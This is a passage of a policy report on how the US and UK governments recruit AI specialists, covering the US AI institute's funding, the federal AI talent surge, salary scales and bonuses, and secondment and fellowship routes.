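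The Biden administration requested a modest expansion of a standards agency, while Sunak's government had set out to build a research team. Even the full increase might not have closed the gap between the two countries. The 14 computer scientists would have been fewer than the researchers Britain already had in February 2024, and NIST would have shared them between the institute and its other AI programmes.

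No law established the US institute or authorised its funding, so Kelly had to rely on a small allowance within NIST's appropriation. The British institute had no dedicated statute either, but a British government with a majority in Parliament can usually fund a new unit through a ministry's budget, while the US Congress controls spending more directly. In December 2024, industry groups whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still urging Congress to make the institute permanent.

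Federal hiring procedure probably slowed the institute down, especially before NIST began to use its new authorities in mid-2024. The government had tried to speed up hiring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that agencies had completed all 13 of the AI management and hiring steps it checked, including a review of hiring flexibilities and new guidance on pay. But an agency could complete some of these steps just by considering a change, so the audit is weak evidence that agencies were hiring faster. Christiano's case suggests that the process could move quickly when the commerce secretary wanted it to. Faster procedures would also have helped the institute only to a limited extent, because it could not afford many more people.

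By late 2024, candidates had another reason to hesitate, because the next president might close the institute. Trump had promised to repeal the executive order behind much of NIST's AI work, and he won the election in November. Someone moving from a frontier lab would also have had to accept lower pay and a new probationary period.

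## What was the federal AI talent surge, and whom did it hire?

While NIST was trying to staff one small institute, agencies across the US government were recruiting AI specialists under the same executive order, in a drive the White House called the National AI Talent Surge. It wanted recruits who would use AI in public services, write and enforce rules for it, and oversee federal research. By November 2024, a year after the surge began, officials counted over 250 recruits. Probably only a small minority were frontier researchers.

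### What the order required

The talent section of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) mostly told officials to make hiring easier, with deadlines counted from 30 October 2023. The order set no target for the number of recruits and provided no money for their salaries. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was responsible for much of the work and kept closely to the early deadlines.

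| Deadline | Requirement | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | Convene a task force on AI talent | Convened it on 17 November |
| 29 December 2023 | Review the need for direct-hire authority and consider excepted-service appointments | Authorised both on 29 December |
| 28 January 2024 | Coordinate a pooled recruitment | Opened applications on 29 January |
| 27 February 2024 | Issue guidance on pay | Issued it on 27 February |
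| 27 April 2024 | Report to the president on progress | Reported on 26 April |

A White House deputy chief of staff convened the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. Its members included OPM, the Presidential Personnel Office and the General Services Administration, which ran two technology fellowships. The order required the task force to speed up hiring and to track it, so the main public account of the surge comes from the people who ran it.

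Direct-hire authority was the most important new tool. OPM let all agencies use it to hire IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts for AI work. According to GAO, the authority covered the upper half of the General Schedule, from grade 9 to grade 15, and was to last until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdrew it.

Agencies used direct hire in only about 30% of their postings for AI and related jobs over the first six months, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). OPM's new authority did not exist for the first two of those months, and it never covered some of the roles the surge was meant to fill, such as lawyer and economist.

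OPM also let agencies adjust the usual qualifications and make excepted-service appointments of up to four years for people working on the order. An agency facing one of Biden's deadlines could therefore hire a specialist without committing to a permanent post.

### One recruitment, from advert to appointment

Agencies normally advertise their own vacancies and assess their own applicants, even when several want the same kind of person. In a pooled recruitment, they share one advert and one list of qualified candidates. The government had tried this for data scientists in January 2021, when more than 500 people applied within 48 hours for about 62 jobs, according to the Federal CDO Council's *Data Scientist Hiring Pilot*. Twenty-three working specialists helped define the skills and build the assessments for that trial.

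The surge's pooled recruitment, three years later, was also for data scientists, at the second-highest of the General Schedule's 15 grades. Ten specialists from nine agencies agreed on what the job required. OPM then opened applications for five days, or until it had 750, as ClearanceJobs' *White House Launches Hiring Initiative for Data Scientists and AI Experts* (2024) reported. The application form, OPM's *Data Scientist* (2024), and a guide for agencies, OPM's *Cross-Government Hiring* (2025), set out the rest of the process:

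1. Applicants answered yes or no to having at least a year's experience in each of three areas: building tools with machine learning, analysing data, and working with the people who would use the results. A single "no" ruled them out.
2. They sent a résumé and academic transcripts, and chose whether to let other agencies see their application.
3. Specialists reviewed the résumés for the required experience.
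4. OPM put the successful candidates on a shared list, which it expected to issue in about April.
5. An agency with a funded vacancy asked for the list, after certifying that its job needed all three kinds of experience from the first day.
6. The agency chose a candidate, and OPM checked that the person had not withdrawn.
7. The agency made a tentative offer of a permanent job and followed its usual procedure for new staff.

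Applicants still began by rating themselves on a form, but those who exaggerated then had to convince someone who knew the field. This was probably a better filter than the form alone. It was probably weaker than the UK institute's coding tests, because applicants also write their own résumés.

Pooling saved agencies from repeating the same work, but it was not fast. Someone who applied in January would have waited about two months before any agency could see their name. The agency then still had to choose a candidate, make an offer and complete its checks.

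The list also didn't help agencies that had no money for a post. OPM's guide doesn't include the number of people agencies hired from the list. The guide's February 2025 version adds a page on which officials must confirm that their vacancy is exempt from Trump's hiring freeze, for example because it concerns immigration enforcement or veterans' benefits. OPM returned to pooled hiring in December 2025 for the Tech Force, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

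### More applicants than jobs

The task force reported that AI-related job applications to the government's technology talent programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order. The US Digital Service, a White House team that repairs public services, had the largest rise, at 2,325%. The programmes also included the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps, which place technologists in agencies.

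These percentages are less impressive than they look. The Digital Service counted 507 applicants with AI or related skills. If the 2,325% rise is based on that count, it had received only about 21 such applications in the earlier period. The task force also wrote that applications for AI jobs across government had doubled in early 2024, but its table shows a rise of about 200% in applicants to agencies, which would mean they had tripled. If the table reported a doubling as a 200% rise, and the average contains the same error, applications to the programmes nearly tripled rather than nearly quadrupled.

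Even so, agencies had far more applicants than they could hire. The Digital Service expected to hire about eight AI and related staff by the end of August 2024, roughly one for every 63 of those applicants. Over 2,000 people registered for an online job fair that October, and about 3,400 more joined a waiting list, according to OPM (2024). Jennifer Anastasoff, whose non-profit led the coalition behind the fairs, told Government Executive (*Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*) that many technologists wanted to join but were stopped by the job descriptions or the long wait.

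The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps was the surge's most prominent new team. The department, whose responsibilities include border control and airport security, planned to hire 50 AI specialists to work on projects across its agencies, much as the Digital Service did across the government. In April 2024, the task force called the launch of the corps one of the most successful uses of direct-hire authority, although the department had not yet announced its first members.

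The first 15 had started by late July, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. They were studying whether AI could forecast the effects of supply chain disruptions on public safety, and how generative AI could help investigators working on fentanyl, human trafficking and child exploitation. This work mostly involves applying models that others have built, rather than finding out what a new frontier model can do.

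Michael Boyce, the corps' director, said direct hire had helped the department find and keep AI staff, but he complained about federal job titles. In GovCIO's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, he said that many of the people the government wanted did not know what an "IT specialist" was, and he challenged the audience to find that title on a big technology company's careers page. The corps had instead advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert."

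### How many people joined

Officials published three main totals, each measured from the date of the order.

| Date of total | Hires |
|---|---|
| End of March 2024 | Over 150 (over 172 with the talent programmes) |
| 26 July 2024 | Over 200 |
| 12 November 2024 | Over 250 |
| Plan for 30 September 2025 | At least 500 |

Hiring seems to have slowed sharply after the spring. Including the talent programmes, the government hired about 35 people a month in the first five months, then about ten a month until November. The programmes had planned 72 hires between April and August, which would account for almost all of the later growth. Either agencies had nearly stopped hiring outside the programmes, or the programmes hired fewer people than planned, or officials changed what they counted. Each total is a minimum, so the true slowdown may have been milder.

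Whether the surge was on course depends on the version of the plan. In April, the task force wrote that agencies intended to make over 500 additional hires by the end of fiscal year 2025 (30 September 2025). With the people already hired and the talent programmes' own planned hires, the total was over 744. By July, the White House was presenting 500 as the overall goal and said it was nearly halfway there.

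The November figure was close to schedule for reaching 500 hires, since just over half of the 23 months had passed, but it was only a third of 744. Agencies told the task force they needed over 350 people on top of the planned 500, so neither total would have been enough.

### Who counted as an AI hire

The totals cover "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, which the task force defined as those whose main duties matter for "successful and responsible AI outcomes". Its list included data scientists and computer scientists who build and test models, as well as software engineers, product managers, economists, sociologists, programme managers, and legal, privacy and civil rights staff. It also included recruiters who would help agencies fill the other jobs.

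One argument for such a broad definition is that an agency that wants to use AI to process disability claims needs someone who understands privacy law as well as someone who can write the code. But news reports often dropped the second half of the label. Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* called the first 150 "AI experts", and OPM itself called the 250 "AI Practitioners".

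The task force counted AI-specific and AI-enabling hires separately only for the technologists joining the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps in 2024. It classed 35 of them as AI-specific and 51 as AI-enabling. If the same proportion held across the surge, about 100 of the 250 recruits were AI specialists. The share may have been lower in ordinary agencies. When OPM reviewed agencies' AI hiring, it found that most were concentrating on appointing a chief AI officer, which the order required, and on core roles in areas such as governance, risk management and infrastructure.

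An AI specialist in this sense also needed much less expertise than a frontier researcher. The pooled advert required a year's experience writing code with machine learning models, which could be free models trained by someone else. Candidates did not need to have trained a large language model or tested one for dangerous abilities.

The published totals don't show how many frontier researchers the surge hired. Officials did want some. According to GAO, their list of priority skills included researching the emerging capabilities of AI models. The US institute, which probably had a few dozen staff, was the most likely place for them. If the surge's total included the institute, and a third to a half of its staff had worked on frontier models, that would make roughly 10 to 20 people. A few others may have joined the Energy Department or the White House. This estimate is a guess, but the number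 could be near 100 only if the recruits were very different from those the task force described.

The totals have other weaknesses. Agencies reported their own hires, and the published figures don't subtract people who left or identify those agencies would have hired without the order. They also exclude the Defense Department, which planned to take on over 9,000 AI and AI-enabling people by fiscal year 2025. That number probably relies on a broad definition of AI expertise.

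Some recruits may have struggled to do technical work once they arrived. The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI. The sample was small for a workforce of over two million. Lack of access would have mattered most to the researchers who were hardest to recruit.

### Talent surge or "talent blip"?

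GAO's September 2024 audit seemed favorable to the surge, finding that agencies had met all 13 requirements it examined. GAO chose the 13 from more than 100 in the order because they were due by the end of March, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Its auditors compared agencies' documents with the order's wording and interviewed officials.

None of the 13 requirements set a number of people to hire. One required a board that funds technology projects to consider giving priority to AI, and GAO counted it as met because the board had discussed the idea at two meetings. GAO repeated the White House's hiring totals without auditing them, and it did not assess how long hiring took or the quality of the recruits. Its finding is good evidence that officials completed the required administrative steps on time, which federal agencies often fail to do.

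OPM had not finished the work required by an earlier law, the AI in Government Act of 2020. The act required it to create or update an official occupation for AI work, count the federal employees doing such work, and forecast how many each agency would need in two and five years. At a hearing in January 2024, Representative Nancy Mace complained that OPM had produced neither the new occupation nor a study of talent gaps, according to MeriTalk. A month later, Government Executive (2024) reported that OPM was still surveying staff and might estimate the number in AI jobs later.

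Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies how governments use AI, thought these delays could undo the talent surge. In Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), he praised OPM for granting direct-hire authority but warned that without a forecast of AI staffing needs and an occupation for AI, the surge could become a "talent blip". Agencies that do not know how many AI staff they have or will need cannot easily budget for them. They may hire many people while the president is paying attention and then fail to replace them.

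The warning in Ho (2024), a Washington Post essay published that March, rested on a different fact: fewer than 1% of people with PhDs in AI go into public service. The task force took the rise in applications as proof that the public was "ready and motivated" to work on AI in government. Both could be right, because thousands of data scientists and product managers may want a federal job, some of them after the technology industry's layoffs in 2023, while new PhDs still prefer companies and universities. The rise in applications counters the claim that technologists won't work for the government, but it doesn't show that the surge could attract the scarcest experts.

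OPM made some progress on Ho's complaint about planning. In April 2024, it published guidance on classifying AI jobs, after finding that the work was spread across nearly 30 federal occupations. MeriTalk reported that Guy Cavallo, OPM's chief information officer, said AI jobs on the government's recruitment site probably appeared under 50 to 100 categories and that nobody had yet settled how to classify them. The NSF (2024), a federal agency that funds scientific research, had to estimate the size of the federal AI workforce indirectly because agencies were only starting to define and count it.

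The surge ended early for political reasons, so it is unclear whether poor planning would have cut it short anyway. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order. Anastasoff warned that losing the order's hiring provisions would do harm, because it helped to have a president say that technical recruits mattered. Trump revoked the order more than eight months before the hiring plan was due to end, though his administration kept the chief AI officers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Alms (2025) noted that some of the surge's recruits were among the hundreds of thousands of federal employees who left in 2025.

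The gaps in the data remained after the surge ended. In January 2026, the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* warned that agencies were still not giving Congress enough information about their occupations, hiring problems and talent shortages to legislate well.

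## What do governments pay AI researchers?

The talent surge gave American agencies faster ways to appoint people but did little to raise pay. In 2026, the US institute advertised technical jobs at up to $197,200 a year, and the UK institute at up to £145,000. At $1.33 to the pound, these maximums are less than $5,000 apart. Frontier labs pay much higher salaries and also give staff company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

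### How the British salary works

The UK's AI Security Institute has its own pay scale for technical staff. *Misuse Red Team*, its advert for researchers who try to break through models' safeguards, gives the scale for September 2026. Each salary combines a base, fixed for each level, with a technical talent allowance. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base to a pension.

| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer pension contribution |
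|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the salary. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the allowance comes in their ordinary paychecks and that they can spend it however they like, but it doesn't count towards the pension. Someone at the top of Level 5 therefore receives a pension contribution of £17,851, or about 15.5% of their £115,000 salary. That is still generous, but it is only about half of the £33,316 they would receive if the headline rate of 28.97% applied to the whole salary.

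The institute explains the split between base salary and allowance only as "civil service terminology". The base probably keeps each person on an ordinary civil service grade, while the allowance lets the institute pay for a scarce skill without raising the salary of everyone else on that grade. The pay scale supports this explanation, since Levels 6 and 7 have the same base and the institute seems to have created its top level by increasing only the allowance.

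Other digital specialists in government, such as software developers and data engineers, are generally paid under the Digital, Data and Technology pay framework. It also allows extra pay for skills, but it is built around jobs that many departments have. The institute says its research posts fall outside the framework because they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety and advanced AI architectures. A framework designed for ordinary software jobs would probably be a poor way to assess someone's skill at attacking a frontier model's safeguards.

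### A higher base but the same salary

The institute's salaries have not risen with the base. An older AI Security Institute advert, for a research engineer, dates from between February and November 2025. Its total salaries are the same at every level as those of September 2026, and so are the totals in the AI Security Institute's *Sub Team Lead*, which uses an intermediate scale. Only the split has changed, as the top of Level 5 shows:

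| | 2025 scale | Intermediate scale | September 2026 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | £55,805 | £58,040 | £61,620 |
| Allowance | £59,195 | £56,960 | £53,380 |
| Total salary | £115,000 | £115,000 | £115,000 |
| Employer pension contribution at 28.97% | £16,167 | £16,814 | £17,851 |
| Salary plus pension contribution | £131,167 | £131,814 | £132,851 |

Base salary rose by £5,815, or about 10%, and the allowance fell by the same amount. A recruit on the 2026 scale therefore takes home no more than one on the 2025 scale. The only gain is £1,685 a year in pension contributions, which raises the total package by 1.3%.

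Inflation has more than cancelled the pension gain. British prices rose at an annual rate of over 3% for most of 2025. After a year of 3% inflation, £115,000 buys what £111,650 bought before. That £3,350 loss is twice the gain, and the employee can't spend the pension until retirement.

Individual researchers can still get a raise by moving up within a level or being promoted. But Level 7 has a single salary, so the most senior researchers can do neither on this scale. If the institute keeps total pay fixed while civil service base pay rises, the allowance will keep shrinking and the institute's salaries will move back towards those of ordinary officials.

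### American pay bands and the federal ceiling

The US institute hires most of its technical staff into bands IV and V, the top two of NIST's five pay bands for scientists and engineers. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (February 2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a job evaluating American and foreign AI systems. NIST asked for at least a year of relevant technical work at the level below for band IV, and advanced expertise and experience leading technical teams for band V.

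The government also adds locality pay to a recruit's basic rate to reflect local wages. In 2026, this raises the basic rate at NIST by 33.94% in Washington (NIST, 2026) and 46.34% in San Francisco (NIST's 2026 pay chart for San Francisco).

| NIST band | Washington, 2026 | San Francisco, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $121,785–187,093 | $133,060–197,200 |
| V | $169,279–197,200 | $184,950–197,200 |

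The maximum comes from a federal cap on salary and locality pay, which together normally cannot exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior government officials. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists that rate as $197,200.

Suppose NIST hires two researchers who could work in either city. The junior one has a basic rate of $90,925, which locality pay raises to $121,785 in Washington and $133,060 in San Francisco. The senior one has a basic rate of $147,230, which locality pay raises to $197,200 in Washington. In San Francisco, where competition from frontier labs is strongest, locality pay would raise the senior researcher's salary to about $215,500, but the pay ceiling limits it to $197,200, the same as in Washington.

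Promotion can be worth equally little there. A band IV researcher in San Francisco can already earn as much as anyone in band V.

The top of NIST's advertised salary range rose by only 7.5% in three years, from $183,500 (NIST, 2023) to about $197,000. Before a 1% rise at the start of 2026, the range was $120,579 to $195,200 (NIST, *Apply on USAJobs*, December 2025).

Trump plans to freeze civilian pay in 2027 while giving larger raises to law enforcement and military personnel, according to Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026). Trump argued that locality pay would otherwise rise automatically by an average of 20.6% and basic rates by 3.1%, MeriTalk reported. Those increases were unlikely, since Trump had also overridden the formula for 2026, when OPM (2026) recorded a 1% raise and no change in locality percentages. A researcher already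 at the pay ceiling would have gained nothing from them unless the ceiling also rose.

### Bonuses and exceptions

Federal agencies have several ways to pay more than the standard salary, though most of them help junior recruits more than senior ones.

The most widely available extra payment is a recruitment incentive, a bonus for someone who agrees to stay for a set period. The normal limit is 25% of annual pay for each year of service, for up to four years. In December 2025, OPM director Scott Kupor announced in *Final Regulations on Recruitment and Relocation Incentives* that, from February 2026, agencies could offer 50% a year for a critical need without asking OPM. The total still cannot exceed one year's pay.

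OPM's *Payment and Termination Calculations* uses the example of a recruit who earns $121,785, which is also the bottom of the US institute's range, and agrees to stay for a year and a half. The normal limit allows a bonus of $45,669 ($121,785 × 25% × 1.5), and the higher limit of 50% allows $91,339. Under the higher limit, a recruit who agreed to stay for two years could get a bonus of a full year's salary.

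The new rule helps recruits at the salary ceiling less, because an employee's total pay in a calendar year, including bonuses, is generally limited to $253,100. A recruit earning a salary of $197,200 can therefore receive up to $55,900 in bonuses that year. An ordinary 25% incentive, worth $49,300, fits under the limit. A 50% incentive would be worth $98,600, so the agency would have to defer about $42,700 of it.

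Recruits who accept these bonuses and then break the agreement must repay the part they haven't earned, according to OPM's *Recruitment Incentives*. OPM's list of eligible jobs includes the General Schedule and senior scientific posts but not NIST's own pay bands by name, although OPM can add other categories at an agency's request. The institute's adverts don't offer a bonus.

Agencies have less freedom in what they pay to keep staff than in what they pay to recruit them. Government Executive (2024) reported that they can pay a retention incentive of up to 25% to one employee, or 10% to each member of a group who might leave. Kupor did not extend the new rule to these payments because the law does not allow it, so an agency that wants to pay more must still ask OPM. A manager could double a new recruit's bonus without OPM's permission, but not the retention incentive for an employee with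 an offer from a lab.

Agencies can also repay up to $10,000 of an employee's student loans each year, up to a total of $60,000. This could matter to a recent graduate, but hardly to an experienced lab researcher.

Special rates are higher salaries for jobs that agencies struggle to fill. Agencies need approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to use them for AI staff (Hinton, 2025, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*). Special rates can raise the pay of junior staff, but the law caps them at $197,200 (OPM, *2027 Special Rates for Certain Law Enforcement Personnel*). A few senior scientific posts can pay up to $209,600, or $228,000 in some agencies.

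Critical position pay could make a bigger difference. Congress created it in 1990 for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise, and it can cover up to 800 posts across the government at once. Agencies have rarely used it. In August 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026) made it easier to pay up to $253,100, 28% above the ordinary ceiling. OPM can now approve even higher salaries without going to the president each time.

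The $197,200 in the US institute's adverts is not an absolute legal limit. In May 2026, Trump approved salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 people working on national security investments, such as critical minerals projects. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) argued that $253,100 had not kept pace with private pay for some exceptional skills and that the government had too few people with deal-making experience. The same argument applies at least as well to frontier AI researchers.

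An agency must still fund the salaries and justify each exception. Paying ten researchers $253,100 each would have used about a quarter of the US institute's $10 million annual allowance under Biden, before the cost of benefits or computing power.

The Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for about two years, launched with expected salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. These are similar to NIST's, but Tech Force recruits can also take leave from a private employer and keep their deferred compensation, which at a technology company often includes shares they have not yet fully earned. For a senior researcher, keeping that compensation could be worth far more than any increase in the federal pay ceiling. In June 2026, OPM said it had hired about 200 technologists but had only just taken on the first to come directly from a partner company.

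### What other employers pay

Job adverts are a better guide to ordinary pay at AI companies than the most famous offers. Some of Anthropic's 2025 adverts for research engineers offered $315,000 to $560,000 a year before equity. Even the bottom of that range is 60% above the federal pay ceiling. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but only a tiny number of researchers could expect anything similar.

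Equity makes the gap much wider. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The amount probably varies widely between employees, and they cannot freely sell shares in a private company or be sure of their future value. But a researcher who received a third of the average would still get $500,000 a year in shares, two and a half times the most that NIST normally pays.

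Some non-profits also pay more than the government. METR, the model-testing group formerly called ARC Evals, has advertised research jobs at roughly $250,000 to $450,000. This makes hiring harder for the US institute because METR offers similar work and a similar sense of public purpose. A researcher who turns down a lab's pay to work on safety could therefore still have a financial reason not to join the government.

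Governments can compete more easily with universities on pay. A new assistant professor of computer science at an American research university typically earns somewhat over $100,000 for a nine-month academic year, and postdoctoral researchers earn much less. The US institute's starting salary of $121,785 should look reasonable to many of these academics.

The UK institute compares even better with British research employers. The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that serves as Britain's national institute for AI and data science, was advertising several jobs in late November 2026:

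| Job at the Turing Institute | Salary |
|---|---|
| Research associate | £46,415–52,494 |
| Senior research associate | £57,000–59,000 |
| Partner or distinguished scientist | £96,000–115,000 |

The UK institute's lowest technical salary is £65,000, which is £6,000 above the top of the Turing Institute's range for senior research associates. One of the distinguished scientists will work on large language models but will earn no more than someone at Level 5 of the UK institute's scale. The Turing Institute's senior posts are permanent, but the UK institute has hired many of its specialists for two years.

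### Does pay decide who comes?

Both governments have hired people despite low pay, and those who joined the UK institute tend to cite reasons other than money. Irving, its former chief scientist, described the work there as "extremely motivating", and Gal stressed its impact. The institute chose these quotations for its careers page, so they are not a fair sample. Davies's choice of the institute over San Francisco is better evidence that pay is not always decisive. But everyone who took a government job found the pay acceptable, so to learn how much pay matters, the institutes would also have to ask people who rejected their offers or never applied.

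Recruiters, including the British Taskforce, are more likely to see pay as a problem. OPM blamed pay for some of the government's earlier failures to recruit from the investment industry. Officials who want bigger budgets or looser rules have a reason to emphasise pay, but the gap is large enough to make their complaint believable.

How much pay matters probably depends on the recruit's alternatives. A postdoctoral researcher who would otherwise stay at a university may get a raise by joining the government. A PhD student with an offer from a frontier lab would take a large pay cut, but has no shares to give up and can return to industry after a couple of years.

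Lab employees who move to government generally give up more pay the more senior they are. The top salary at the UK institute is 2.2 times the lowest, and at the US institute it is 1.6 times the lowest advertised. Lab pay rises much more steeply with seniority, largely because senior staff receive more equity. A researcher who left a lab job paying a $315,000 salary and $500,000 a year in shares to work for two years at the federal pay ceiling would lose over $1.2 million.

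The UK institute advertised a salary of £105,000 to £145,000 for someone to lead the team that tests controls on potentially misaligned models, manage other researchers and deal directly with frontier labs. A person with the right experience could probably earn several times as much at one of those labs.

Some of the most senior people have already sold enough shares to live comfortably on a government salary, so they are not always the hardest to attract. The financial obstacle is probably greatest for experienced researchers who are still waiting for most of their equity. A raise of £10,000 might attract a good postdoctoral researcher, but it would make little difference to this group. Letting them keep earning their shares while in government would help them more, though it would also leave them with a financial stake in companies they might have to test.

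## How do secondments, fellowships and tours of duty work?

Governments can get around part of the pay gap by borrowing people or hiring them for a short time. In a secondment, a university or non-profit lends someone to the government and often keeps paying them. In a fellowship, the government or a charity pays someone to spend a year or two in an agency or a legislator's office. Both are tours of duty, meaning stints in government that are intended to be temporary.

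| Route | Employer | Who pays | Length | Authority | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | | | |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act, on detail | University or non-profit | Employer, agency or both | Up to 2 years, plus 2 more | Can lead projects but not rate or discipline staff | Returns to old job |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act, by appointment | Agency, for the period | Employer, agency or both | Same | Same | Same |
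| NIST guest researcher | Usually a university or company | Usually the employer | Set by agreement | Research only | Agreement ends |
| Special government employee | Agency | Agency, or nobody | Up to 130 days a year | Depends on the post | Leaves or gets a new appointment |
| Presidential Innovation Fellow | General Services Administration | Host agency | 1 year, plus 1 more | Senior adviser | Finds own next job |
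| US Digital Corps | Federal government | Federal government | 2 years | Junior specialist | Can become permanent |
| Horizon | Outside the host office | Horizon | 6 or 12 months, renewable | Host directs the work | Finds own next job |
| TechCongress | Outside the host office | TechCongress | About a year | Host directs the work | Some get jobs in Congress |
| **United Kingdom** | | | | | |
| Secondment | Home organisation | Negotiable | Normally up to 2 years | Set by agreement | Returns to old job |
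| Joint post | University and government | Usually shared | Set by agreement | Can lead research | Returns to university full-time |
| Fixed-term contract | Government | Government | Normally up to 2 years | Same as other civil servants | Leaves, or wins an extension or a permanent post |
| Consultancy | Own firm | Government, through a fee | Set by contract | Does the work in the contract | Contract ends |

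### Borrowing staff in the United States

The main American law for borrowing staff is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). It lets federal agencies take people on loan from universities, state and local governments, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. Companies are not eligible, so OpenAI could not use the act to lend an engineer to the US institute.

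Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, a non-profit qualifies only if one of its main functions is to offer services such as advice or research to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. An agency must certify that a non-profit meets this test before borrowing staff from it. A group like METR, which tests AI models for companies as well as governments, would have to argue that it qualifies.

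The person must also have held a career position with their employer for at least 90 days. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants, so an American PhD student in Nitarshan Rajkumar's position would probably have needed another route.

If NIST wants to borrow a computer science professor for two years, it can give the professor a temporary federal appointment, normally at the bottom of the pay range for the grade. It can also take the professor on detail, which means that the university remains the employer. If the professor then works on a particular project instead of filling an established post, the university pays its usual salary and NIST can repay all, some or none of it. A professor who earns more than the federal ceiling might avoid a pay cut this way, if NIST and the university agreed on who would bear the cost. The federal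 Office of Evaluation Sciences, which studies whether public programmes work, uses this arrangement and reimburses the home institution.

The professor could lead the project, assign tasks and set deadlines, but could not write NIST employees' annual appraisals or reward or discipline them. After two years, or four with an extension, the professor would return to the university. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan, so NIST should not hire the professor permanently, even if both wanted it.

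OPM says that agencies underuse these loans, partly because they wrongly believe that OPM must approve each one. Even without that approval, the process is slow. The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* says that it takes three to six months on average to get from starting the paperwork to starting work, and can take a year.

NIST also offers guest researcher positions at the US institute. Guest researchers can come from industry, but they cannot make decisions on the agency's behalf, and one from a frontier lab could hardly test that lab's models independently.

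An expert who wants to keep a company job can instead become a special government employee, with or without federal pay, for up to 130 days in any 365. Elon Musk held this status in 2025. The limit averages two and a half days a week, which is enough to advise an agency but makes it hard to run a long series of experiments.

### Fellowships

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme recruits mid- to late-career technologists. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs it, hires them as full-time federal employees and assigns them to other agencies as senior advisers. The salary was $163,964 in January 2024, according to the programme's *Common questions*. Because the host agency also covers overheads, it pays about $380,000 or more a year, according to the programme's form for agencies. That is over twice what NIST allowed for each new AI employee in its 2025 budget request.

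GSA created a Presidential Innovation Fellows class devoted entirely to AI to support Biden's executive order (*Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*). The 2026 class had 17 fellows at ten agencies, including NIST, according to GSA. Their projects included AI tools for issuing infrastructure permits faster and AI training for staff who serve veterans. Like most of the talent surge's work, these projects are about using AI rather than testing frontier models.

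The US Digital Corps hires people at the start of their careers for two years. They begin at grade 9 of the General Schedule, which paid $57,118 to $91,873 in 2024, depending on location (USAJOBS). Those who finish can move into a permanent job at their agency without restarting the hiring process. Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, reported that 87% of that summer's 71 graduates were continuing in full-time government roles. Kuang directs the programme and has an interest in its success. The 87% leaves out anyone who dropped out before graduating, but few seem to have done so, since the corps took on 70 people in 2024 (U.S. Digital Corps, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

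Other fellowships depend on private money. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. It trains them part-time for about three months, helps them find a host and pays them while the host directs their work. For 2027 it offers $130,000 to ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 to senior ones, plus $17,000 towards benefits, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The senior rate is about as much as the US institute can pay its most senior scientists.

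Horizon's fellows do policy work, such as advising officials or preparing legislation, so they add little to the government's ability to test models. Over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, which can include jobs at think tanks.

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its founder, Travis Moore, had been an aide to Representative Henry Waxman and had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's technical questions, so he took them to a large technology company, which left him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress had placed nearly 100 fellows by the end of 2023, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, Politico, 2023).

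### Borrowing staff in Britain

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce used several temporary routes at once in the summer of 2023. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang joined on secondment to develop "social evaluations", or tests of how frontier models might affect society. They are co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology. The Taskforce did not announce how long they would stay or who would pay them. In a typical secondment, the person stays on the home organisation's payroll and the government repays some or all of the cost.

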